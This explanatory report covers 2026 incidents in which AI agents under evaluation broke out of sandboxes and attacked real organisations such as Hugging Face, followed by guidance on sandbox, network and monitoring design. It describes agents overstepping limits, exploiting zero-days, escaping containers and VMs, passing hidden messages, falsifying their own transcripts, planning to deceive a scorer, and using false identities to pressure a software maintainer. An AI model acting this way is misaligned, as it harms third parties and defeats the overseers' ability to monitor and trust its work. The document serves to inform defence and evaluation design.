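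The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a specific vulnerability in a target program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, some with budgets that let them run for days. It meant each agent to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

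### The package service

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed. Other agents made similar attempts and shared what they learned in the notes described earlier. By 26 May, the agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory.

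Other agents misused WebCache on the same day. They found six publicly visible access tokens (strings that work like passwords) belonging to Hugging Face users. They used these to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a small program there to relay their requests to other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory itself through a previously unknown flaw in an old function for renewing access tokens. They installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. Their traffic became so heavy that Artifactory stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions and told JFrog about the flaw. It also stopped giving new workloads the shared credential that the agents had misused.

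The repair lasted less than two days. The new server came online early on 6 July, cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached a public bug-tracking website. On 13 July agents exploited another zero-day to run code on the server. They stole the key that signs its access tokens, which let them issue their own administrator credentials. OpenAI helped JFrog test its patches. The release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff, according to *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026).

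The agents' message board did not depend on a flaw, so no patch of this kind would have closed it. After the rebuild, agents wrote messages in folder names, which required only permission to install packages. Wijk and colleagues understand that JFrog did not specifically design Artifactory to stop users from communicating. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment.

### Containers and virtual machines

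On 9 July, two agents independently took control of the virtual machines (VMs) around their sandboxes. OpenAI does not report any agent crossing from a VM to the physical host, so the hypervisor may have stopped them from reaching it, although the layers inside the VM failed to contain them.

Some agents used their power outside the container to falsify the record of their own work. They replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, so that an agent could appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries they found were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler cases. An operator who relies on records made inside the sandbox may therefore lose reliable evidence when an agent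 escapes.

On 19 July, agents escaped from a container by exploiting a publicly recorded Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, on the machine that ran Artifactory. They adapted an existing exploit to the machine and gained root privileges outside the container. They also gained administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to a security monitoring tool. This activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later rebuilt the affected systems and required a microVM for every workload in this environment.

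Hugging Face's containers failed instead because one of them had overly broad cluster permissions. The agents first ran code there in a container that processed users' datasets. Its permissions let an agent enter a more privileged container and, from there, gain root on the host. OpenAI's account of this step mentions no kernel flaw, so a fully patched kernel would probably not have prevented it.

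OpenAI's agents did not break out of one outside sandbox, a container hosted by Modal, which rents out computing power. The container belonged to a Modal customer whose service let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The agents gained root inside it and used it as their base for the attack, but Modal says its platform and isolation were not compromised.

### Network controls

On 9 July, network controls delayed the second agent because OpenAI enforced them outside the VM that the agent had taken over. But the controls had to let packages through, and the agent got past them through a flaw in Artifactory, a package repository manager.

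Once the agents were online, Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. The base at Modal helped the agents avoid this. They also passed information through ordinary public services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages. A blocklist would have had to include many harmless websites to stop this.

Hugging Face kept its source code off the public internet, behind a virtual private network (VPN) that admits only approved machines. The agents found a VPN key among the company's stored secrets and used it to enrol their base at Modal as an approved machine. They could then download code through the VPN.

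### Credentials

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return its own private files, including production credentials. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack. That afternoon, another flaw in how Hugging Face processed datasets let an agent run commands on the company's servers.

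In less than 13 hours, the agents went from one container to host-level access in several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 of the servers' workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging system.

The agents did less harm to Hugging Face than their access would have allowed. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and the similar benchmark CyberGym. The agents also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the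 agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service as a simulation.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and replaced the affected credentials, but OpenAI's systems still held traces of the earlier break-in. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in readable parts of Artifactory's storage. They used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI started each run in its own container, but that gave little protection while a shared service kept what previous agents had stolen.

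### Alarms that OpenAI did not act on

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents messaging each other and making forbidden connections to the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

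The third chance was the early July outage. Responders discovered that someone had gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and they repaired the server. But the incident response leaders did not understand why the messages between agents mattered. OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a faulty server and restarted the evaluations two days later.

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, but Hugging Face did, with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

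At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity linked to Artifactory. The agents kept going while responders investigated, and broke out of the Artifactory container almost four hours later. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had used them, so OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably the attacker. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

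OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is judging in hindsight, and when the staff on call received an alert in June, they understood roughly what was happening and let the run continue.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

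Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. As described earlier, the messages were concentrated on unsolved tasks, which fits that explanation. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so an agent assigned one of them could succeed only by cheating.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the flag for any task. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting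 the flags they already had.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. One agent with a large budget assigned work to many others. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the group information about the scorer. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

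OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface did not allow it. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to take control of the system, and changed the time. The training software rewarded it for completing the task. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs used to produce the research model. An impossible or broken task can therefore do harm beyond a single attempt by teaching a model to look for ways around its limits.

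The evidence on motive is good but has limits. The agents seemed to assume that nobody would score their written reasoning, so they had little reason to falsify it. However, there was so much text that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read it, and they found mistakes in its analysis. OpenAI also chose the period they studied and could remove non-public information from their report. Their agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the missed alarms.

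### Tests with the internet left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. All four happened in tests built by Irregular that were meant to be offline, after a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

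In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen there to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

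Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. It later partly revised this view, writing that its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns. Human error left the connection open, but that does not fully explain the models' behavior.

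Other developers had similar problems with Irregular's tests. A Meta model exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems, and Meta blamed an Irregular misconfiguration, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says Meta did not name the company the model attacked. An OpenAI model attacked a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target.

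Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test run by the evaluator Irregular. Google knew by July but confirmed it only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified a target as real. Irregular told Axios in July that it was still investigating (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Four developers used Irregular, so a weakness in its setup could affect all of them.

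The case of Kimi K3, a publicly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is less clear. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the model got out of a sandbox during a test by the US research company Frontier Security, but did not try to break into other organisations. Frontier had used Inspect, free testing software from AISI. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* adds that the model reached GitHub, a website for sharing code, and that Frontier had not intentionally allowed internet access. AISI called Frontier's claims inaccurate and said users are responsible for configuring the software. If AISI is right, Kimi K3 used an opening the testers had left rather than escaping.

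### Tests with the internet open by design

AISI had its own incident in July. It had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI ran a set of tests 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

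In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

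The agents ran in VMs and did everything through the network connection that AISI had provided, so they did not need to break out of the VMs and did not try. A network filter that allowed downloads but blocked posts and messages would have hindered them much more than a stronger VM would have.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response, but AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the agent and that it had no system for watching the evaluation in real time.

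Agents have also misused web access during training. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis while working on research tasks. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then found edits by OpenAI agents on its sites and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. According to a report quoted by Willison, OpenAI has added monitoring since a breach involving Medicare, so that staff can stop training immediately if models use the internet in unauthorised ways.

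In October, Anthropic described more activity by its agents in a blog post that did not name the websites involved. Two people with knowledge of the incidents told *The New York Times*, which Willison quotes, that the agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

### Comparing the causes

Only OpenAI's agents are known to have broken through several technical barriers. In the Irregular tests, someone could have found the problem beforehand by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet. At AISI, the agents' network access worked as intended, and the mistake was to assume that they would use it only for downloads. Anthropic similarly distinguishes access left open by misconfiguration from access granted deliberately in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

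Many of these incidents happened after an agent got stuck on its task. OpenAI's agents had tasks that nobody had ever solved. In two of the Anthropic incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. AISI's instructions sometimes led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task within its limits. Removing impossible tasks should reduce such attempts but would not prevent them all, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

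Developers can't rely on complaints from victims to learn that an agent has left its test. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two that the company could reach had noticed nothing. Hugging Face did notice, but it had a security team and automated analysis of its alerts.

The Decoder reports that METR has urged independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's cases, and AISI also plans to work with METR. For now, most of what is known about the incidents comes from the organisations whose agents caused them, and some have disclosed more detail than others.

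| Incident | Cause | Boundary crossed | Harm | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Flaws in the package service and Hugging Face's systems; exposed credentials | Package service, network controls and sandboxes inside VMs; Hugging Face's containers | Code run on 41 workers; credentials, five datasets and four code repositories accessed | Staff saw forbidden internet access around 26 May; OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began |
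| Anthropic and Irregular, January to July 2026 | Internet open by mistake | None in the sandbox; the victims' own defences | Production data and credentials taken; malicious package run on 15 systems | About three months for the earliest of the first three; about seven for the January case |
| Meta and Irregular, disclosed August 2026 | Internet open by mistake | None in the sandbox; the victim's own defences | One company's systems breached | Meta has given no date for the breach |
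| Google and Irregular, May 2026 | Irregular test that reached real systems | The victims' own defences | Three companies' systems accessed; no harm, according to Google | Up to about two months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, reported August 2026 | Disputed: escape or configuration mistake | Disputed | No attack on others | Found by the testers |
| AISI, July 2026 | Internet open by design | None | False identities and malicious code aimed at real people; no lasting harm found | About three days; contained within an hour of the alert |

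## How are sandboxes for agent evaluations designed?

The agents that targeted real people in AISI's July tests did so through an open internet connection, without escaping their virtual machines (VMs). Almost a year earlier, AISI had published a protocol that separates the decision about how strongly to isolate a machine from the decision about how much network access to give it. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI have also described how they confine agents.

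### Separate grades for tools, host and network

AISI's free testing software, Inspect, can run agents in several kinds of sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, explains that existing sandboxes were too limited for testing agents. Some could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet.

The toolkit's protocol grades isolation on three scales. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to the host or damaging it. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can contact. The technical lead and a senior person responsible for the risk choose the levels for each evaluation.

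A model that can only search a fixed set of documents can't run code, so it needs little host isolation. A model that practises hacking needs strong host isolation and may also need a network of simulated targets. AISI's July tests combined strong host isolation with almost no network isolation, a difference that a single overall grade could easily have hidden.

The toolkit offers three main kinds of sandbox. AISI suggests Docker for getting started and for tests that need a few connected containers. Kubernetes suits larger or more complex environments because it starts and stops containers as demand changes. For high-risk evaluations, AISI recommends VMs managed by Proxmox, which runs VMs on one's own servers. Docker and Kubernetes containers normally share the host's kernel, so moving from Docker to Kubernetes adds scale but little protection.

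In 2025 AISI was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that attack their sandboxes. Its current documentation is more cautious. *Sandboxing* warns users not to rely on an unprivileged account to contain an adversarial model, which may gain root inside its container. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but users must install security updates themselves.

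METR built its own platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect, and it combines many of these choices into two levels, which METR's *Isolation Levels* calls "standard" and "strict". At the standard level, the agent usually gets an ordinary container, and the task's author decides what it can reach. At the strict level, the container runs without extra privileges, the person launching the evaluation controls the network, and the agent gets gVisor or a microVM. Hawk won't start a strict evaluation unless it can apply all of these controls.

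None of Hawk's stronger sandboxes can give an agent access to a GPU, so a strict task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container, and only if the operator explicitly allows it. This container isolates the agent from the host least, and the GPU driver gives the agent more to attack. To compensate, METR advises blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval of actions or using a dedicated machine.

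### Why the model and the controller stay outside

The controller is the program that runs an evaluation. In Inspect, it stays outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, the controller sends it into the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers.

This separation keeps sensitive data away from the agent's code. Hawk's controller holds the credentials for contacting the model, and the sandbox has neither a key nor the service's address. The controller can also keep the scoring rules and the record of the run outside the sandbox. If the agent crashes its sandbox, the controller can still report what happened.

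Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in Claude Cowork to make the product more reliable. The first version ran the whole agent inside the VM, so the product stopped working whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside the VM, so only the code that the agent runs stays inside. The company says this had little effect on security because the VM still enforces the limits on files and network traffic.

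One advantage of the earlier version was that no program outside the VM could grant the agent an exception. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an outside process decides whether each command has to run in the sandbox. A malicious instruction or a tired user can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox. A controller in an evaluation is safer if it cannot grant such exceptions.

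The controller also has to read the sandbox's output. AISI warns that an agent might one day use that output to attack Inspect's own code. A more immediate risk is a badly designed tool. Inspect runs its tools as part of the controller, and a tool's work runs in the sandbox only if the tool explicitly sends it there. A custom tool can therefore reach the internet even when the container is offline.

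Some model developers also offer web search and code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR tells evaluators to treat these tools as internet access. Hawk can block them, and its error message omits the setting that would unblock them because the model under test may read it.

### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic's account covers commercial products, but evaluation designers face many of the same choices. The company uses a different boundary for each of its three main products.

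| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files from the current session | No lasting workspace or access to the user's computer |
| Claude Code | User's computer, within limits set by the operating system | Can read files, but can write only in the project folder; no network by default | User has to judge requests for exceptions |
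| Claude Cowork | VM on the user's computer | Folders the user has chosen | Slower to start; security software on the host can't see inside |

Anthropic sets the sandbox boundary according to how well users can supervise the agent. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can read the commands it proposes. Its sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, since the agent no longer had to ask before taking actions that were safe inside it. Cowork's users may not understand such requests, so Anthropic gave them a fixed boundary instead.

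In all three products, Anthropic limits the environment first and relies on the model's behaviour second, because both the model and automatic checks can fail. In one prompt injection test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. An automatic check in Claude Code misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

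Anthropic also recommends using established components where possible. As described earlier, its hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held, but a network filter it had built itself failed. Evaluation teams often have to write software to connect standard components, and this evidence suggests they should test that software most thoroughly.

### OpenAI's new architecture

OpenAI redesigned its research environment after the attack on Hugging Face. The new design assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine, possibly through a zero-day.

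Risky code now has to run in a VM-based sandbox. Two separate sets of network controls apply, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Neither the agent's workload nor a compromised service is supposed to be able to change them. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even through another system. The only exception is a service that supplies stored copies of online material for particular tasks.

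OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. This matters as much as the second network layer, because if both layers permit traffic to the same package service, a flaw in that service can let an agent past both. The old environment also had several layers, but all of them allowed traffic to Artifactory.

OpenAI plans to attack these environments regularly with its own models. This should catch mistakes that staff introduce when they change the system, and it is a reasonable response to attackers that search so thoroughly. OpenAI said some of this work was still in progress, and it has not yet shown how well the new design performs.

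### A fresh environment for every run

Inspect gives each attempt at a task its own sandbox and normally deletes it afterwards. This prevents one attempt from affecting the next and removes any stolen passwords or half-finished exploits. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends the same approach for coding agents, or at least rebuilding long-lived VMs on a schedule, such as weekly.

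Sandboxing mainly slows evaluations down, though NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Large environments are slower, and METR reports that the first microVM using a large image on a new machine can take a few minutes to start. Inspect lets users keep a sandbox for debugging, because deleting it also deletes evidence.

A fresh sandbox does not help if agents can leave things for each other elsewhere, as they did in Artifactory and on GitHub. Anthropic expects a similar problem as products give agents more lasting memory, because a malicious instruction saved there would return at the start of every session.

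Changes can also survive in folders shared with the host. By default, Inspect refuses to give a Docker sandbox write access to the host's files. AISI explains that an agent with access to even one folder could rewrite the settings for later runs and give them more privileges. Evaluators can copy files into the sandbox instead, or override the rule if a task needs write access. The rule covers only shared files, not the other configuration mistakes described earlier.

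### Files that trusted programs use later

An agent can also cause harm through files it is supposed to write. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security describe sandbox escapes in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something inside the sandbox that a trusted program outside later ran or treated as safe, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

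According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar sorted its seven findings into four groups. In the first, products relied on lists of forbidden actions that could not cover everything an operating system allows. In the second, products treated project settings as harmless data, although the settings could start programs. In the third, products approved commands by name without checking what the rest of the command would do. The fourth involved powerful background services outside the sandbox.

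Cursor fixed one of the flaws in version 3.0.0, and OpenAI fixed one in Codex. Google left two findings in Antigravity unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit. An attack usually starts with a malicious instruction hidden in a project, so the developer first has to open that project, but Pillar replied that developers do this every day.

In evaluations, files the agent leaves behind can also cause damage when opened outside its sandbox. A scoring program may open them, and a researcher may later load them into an ordinary editor. Running the scorer in a separate sandbox would limit the damage, though it takes more work to set up. NVIDIA goes further for coding agents, saying they should never be able to change configuration files, even with the user's approval. That rule would make some realistic programming tasks impossible, since developers routinely edit such files.

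In a related case, three reported flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code let a project's settings take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading those settings.

### Separate caches and credentials

A shared cache saves time and bandwidth because many runs can reuse one download, but it also lets runs leave files where other runs can find them. Giving each run its own copy, or making the shared copy read-only, prevents this but uses more storage and makes updates slower.

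If agents share a login, the operator can't easily tell which agent did what, or block one without blocking all of them. Cowork gives each session its own limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's account. The user's real credentials stay on the host.

Hawk can keep a credential, such as a password, out of the sandbox. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a proxy, an intermediary outside the sandbox, that adds the credential to requests the evaluator has approved, so the agent can use the service without seeing the credential. Evaluators must set this up carefully, because a website that repeats the details of a request in its reply could reveal the credential to the agent. METR therefore tells them to limit the credential to particular pages. The agent can still misuse whatever those pages allow it to do.

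Removing a shared login does not secure the service behind it. On 9 July, days after OpenAI withdrew Artifactory's shared credential, agents obtained access tokens valid for a year from the rebuilt server without logging in.

### Egress closed by default

Writing for Vercel, Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a microVM alone can't stop an agent from sending data out or attacking other systems. Anthropic, AISI and METR now block network access by default and allow it only when there is a reason. Since its July incident, AISI has required staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

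Inspect creates a container with no network if the user gives it no network settings. But if the user supplies a settings file, that file completely replaces Inspect's own, and Docker then allows outgoing internet traffic unless the file forbids it. A researcher who only wanted to give the container more memory could accidentally connect it to the internet. METR advises evaluators to check the final settings before a sensitive run, because Hawk does not yet test the sandbox boundary automatically.

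Closing the network can also distort the results. If an evaluator using Hawk's strict level forgets to permit a website that a task needs, the agent's connections to it fail, but Hawk reports no error. The agent's low score may then look like a lack of ability.

Most evaluations that need the network therefore use a list of permitted destinations. After the Cowork leak, Anthropic concluded that permitting a destination gives the agent access to every function there, including functions that receive data. Hawk's proxy limits this access by normally passing only requests that fetch something. For example, an agent can copy a project from GitHub but can't upload changes to it. METR acknowledges that an agent can still send data out in the address of a request.

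The flaw that AIR found in Vercel Sandbox shows a further limit of such lists, because the sandbox itself contacted only an approved server. A second filter with the same list might not have helped, because it would have approved the same server, but giving the sandbox no network access would have. Smalley reports that AIR had found no sign of real attacks and that Vercel was still working out a fix on 13 October.

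### Time limits

A time limit gives a stuck agent less opportunity to look for a way out. It also caps the cost of a run and gives staff a definite point to check what happened.

But time is also part of what many evaluations measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's Zero Energy tests took over 15 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do have to let it run for a long time, and those runs need the strongest sandbox.

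A time limit applies to a single run, so it works best if nothing survives that run, including notes in a shared service. Hawk can also limit data transfer. Some of its microVMs stop after moving about 8 GiB in and out, which would interrupt a large theft of data but would not prevent the theft of a password.

### Records, alerts and shutdown

Logs kept outside the sandbox should survive even if the agent takes over everything inside. Hawk's proxy records each request it forwards, including the address and the result. On some microVMs, Hawk also records every program that starts.

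This recording can slow the agent down considerably. In one METR test with half a processor core, a script launching programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 when programs did not have to wait for the recorder. The difference disappeared when 64 such scripts ran at once. Monitoring could therefore cause a task that builds software step by step to run out of time.

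A log kept outside the VM can still give a false account of what happened, because the controller may store a reply that was falsified before it arrived. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use, although Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts. The two statements may refer to different records. Comparing the transcript with network traffic recorded outside the VM would make it harder to pass off a false reply as real.

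Logs can also have gaps. METR warns that its proxy's log may lose entries. When a command produces more than 10 MB of output, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of it and give no error. A VM that confines an agent well also hides it from the host's security software. Cowork's business customers complained about this, and Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring.

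Somebody also has to act on an alert, and in June OpenAI's staff let the run continue. Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI is also building tools to stop all runs of one kind at once and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

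That is a great improvement, but an hour is still a long time for a fast agent. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first of them read the company's private settings. Automatic blocking would be faster, but it would interrupt more legitimate work. This problem is worst in cyber evaluations, where the agent is supposed to attack something and the monitor has to determine whether it is attacking the right target.

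### Decoys

A decoy is something that no legitimate task requires, such as a fake password or an unused server. If an agent accesses one, the operator learns that the agent is exploring beyond its task. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research environment.

After an exercise in which an employee ran a malicious prompt, Anthropic staff discussed the prompt on Slack, the company's messaging service. They then realised that some internal agents read Slack and might follow the prompt, so they added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would let them notice if an agent picked up the message.

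Decoys take few resources to run, but they can affect an evaluation's results. An agent in a hacking test has good reason to try any password it finds, so the decoy must be clearly outside the permitted target. The agent may also waste time on the decoy, or recognise it as a trap and behave more carefully afterwards. An untouched decoy is weak evidence of good behaviour, since the agent may have found another route. There is little published evidence on how often decoys catch agents.

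### An example: a cyber evaluation that needs packages

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program. The agent gets the program, a shell and permission to install software it may need, such as a debugger or a library for analysing code. The evaluation has 200 tasks, and many agents work on them at once.

In the first design, every sandbox can reach a shared package proxy. When an agent asks for a package, the proxy sends a stored copy or downloads one from the public registry. Agents can therefore install almost anything they need without a direct internet connection. OpenAI chose this kind of design before its incident partly because it was more reliable than letting each container contact the registries directly.

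In the second design, the evaluator chooses the packages the tasks need in advance. Staff download and check them, then put them into a read-only image. Each run starts from that image in a new VM with no network. Inspect supports something similar for Docker containers on machines without internet access, and reports an error before the evaluation starts if an image is missing. AISI also recommends specifying the exact version of an image, because a name such as "version 3.12" can refer to different contents after an update.

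| Possible path | Shared package proxy | Read-only packages, no network |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet through a flaw in the proxy | Possible | Gone |
| Leaving notes for other agents | Possible wherever the proxy stores or displays something agents can influence | Gone, except for hidden signals through shared hardware |
| Stealing credentials from the proxy | Possible | Gone |
| Sending data out in requests for packages | Possible if the proxy forwards them | Gone |
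| Receiving a malicious package | Possible throughout the run | Possible only if staff included it beforehand |
| Attacking the hypervisor | Possible if the sandbox is a VM | Possible |
| Using web tools on the model developer's servers | Possible unless switched off | Possible unless switched off |

The second design removes the service that OpenAI's agents used to communicate and to reach the internet. It leaves the hypervisor as the main technical boundary, so the evaluator still has to keep the host updated. It also moves some of the risk to the staff who prepare the image, because their machine needs internet access and handles unknown packages.

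The drawback is that an agent can't install anything the staff did not foresee. Suppose a model could solve 100 of the 200 tasks with the proxy, but 10 of its solutions depend on packages missing from the image. Without the proxy, its score would fall from 50% to 45% although its ability had not changed. The loss would probably be greatest on the hardest tasks, where a good solution is most likely to involve an unusual tool. Tasks that test whether an agent can find and choose software would no longer work.

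Some intermediate designs keep more flexibility. Vercel lets developers change a sandbox's network rules while it is running, so they can install packages first and close the network before running untrusted code. This works if the evaluator knows at the start which packages the agent will need, but an agent that needs another one later has to wait for someone to reopen the connection. Hawk's proxy can instead permit downloads from named package sites throughout the run. Each run has its own proxy, so agents can't use it as shared storage across runs, but the proxy has internet access and an agent can still attack it.

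A closed environment may also lack a package that a task needs, which can make the task impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's agents started probing in that kind of situation. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved as intended, and evaluators who use a read-only image should run such checks inside the finished sandbox, with the network already closed.

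## Is better isolation enough against a capable agent?

Even if an evaluator closes the network, chooses every package in advance and starts each run in a new virtual machine (VM), the agent can still attack the hypervisor. People who have studied the 2026 incidents disagree about whether more careful isolation will be enough. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026), Matthew Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, mostly tries to weigh other people's arguments.

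Green's essay supports both sides. He criticises OpenAI for doing nothing after it noticed the agents' message board in late May, and for rebuilding its package server in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Better engineering would have dealt with both. But he also warns that agents in separate sandboxes can pass each other instructions through services they are allowed to use, which a stronger sandbox does not prevent.

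### Was it just poor engineering?

According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the prevailing view among cybersecurity practitioners is that AI companies simply neglected basic precautions. This view rests on the claims that the agents used ordinary security gaps, that known measures would have closed them, and that a competent company can apply those measures reliably.

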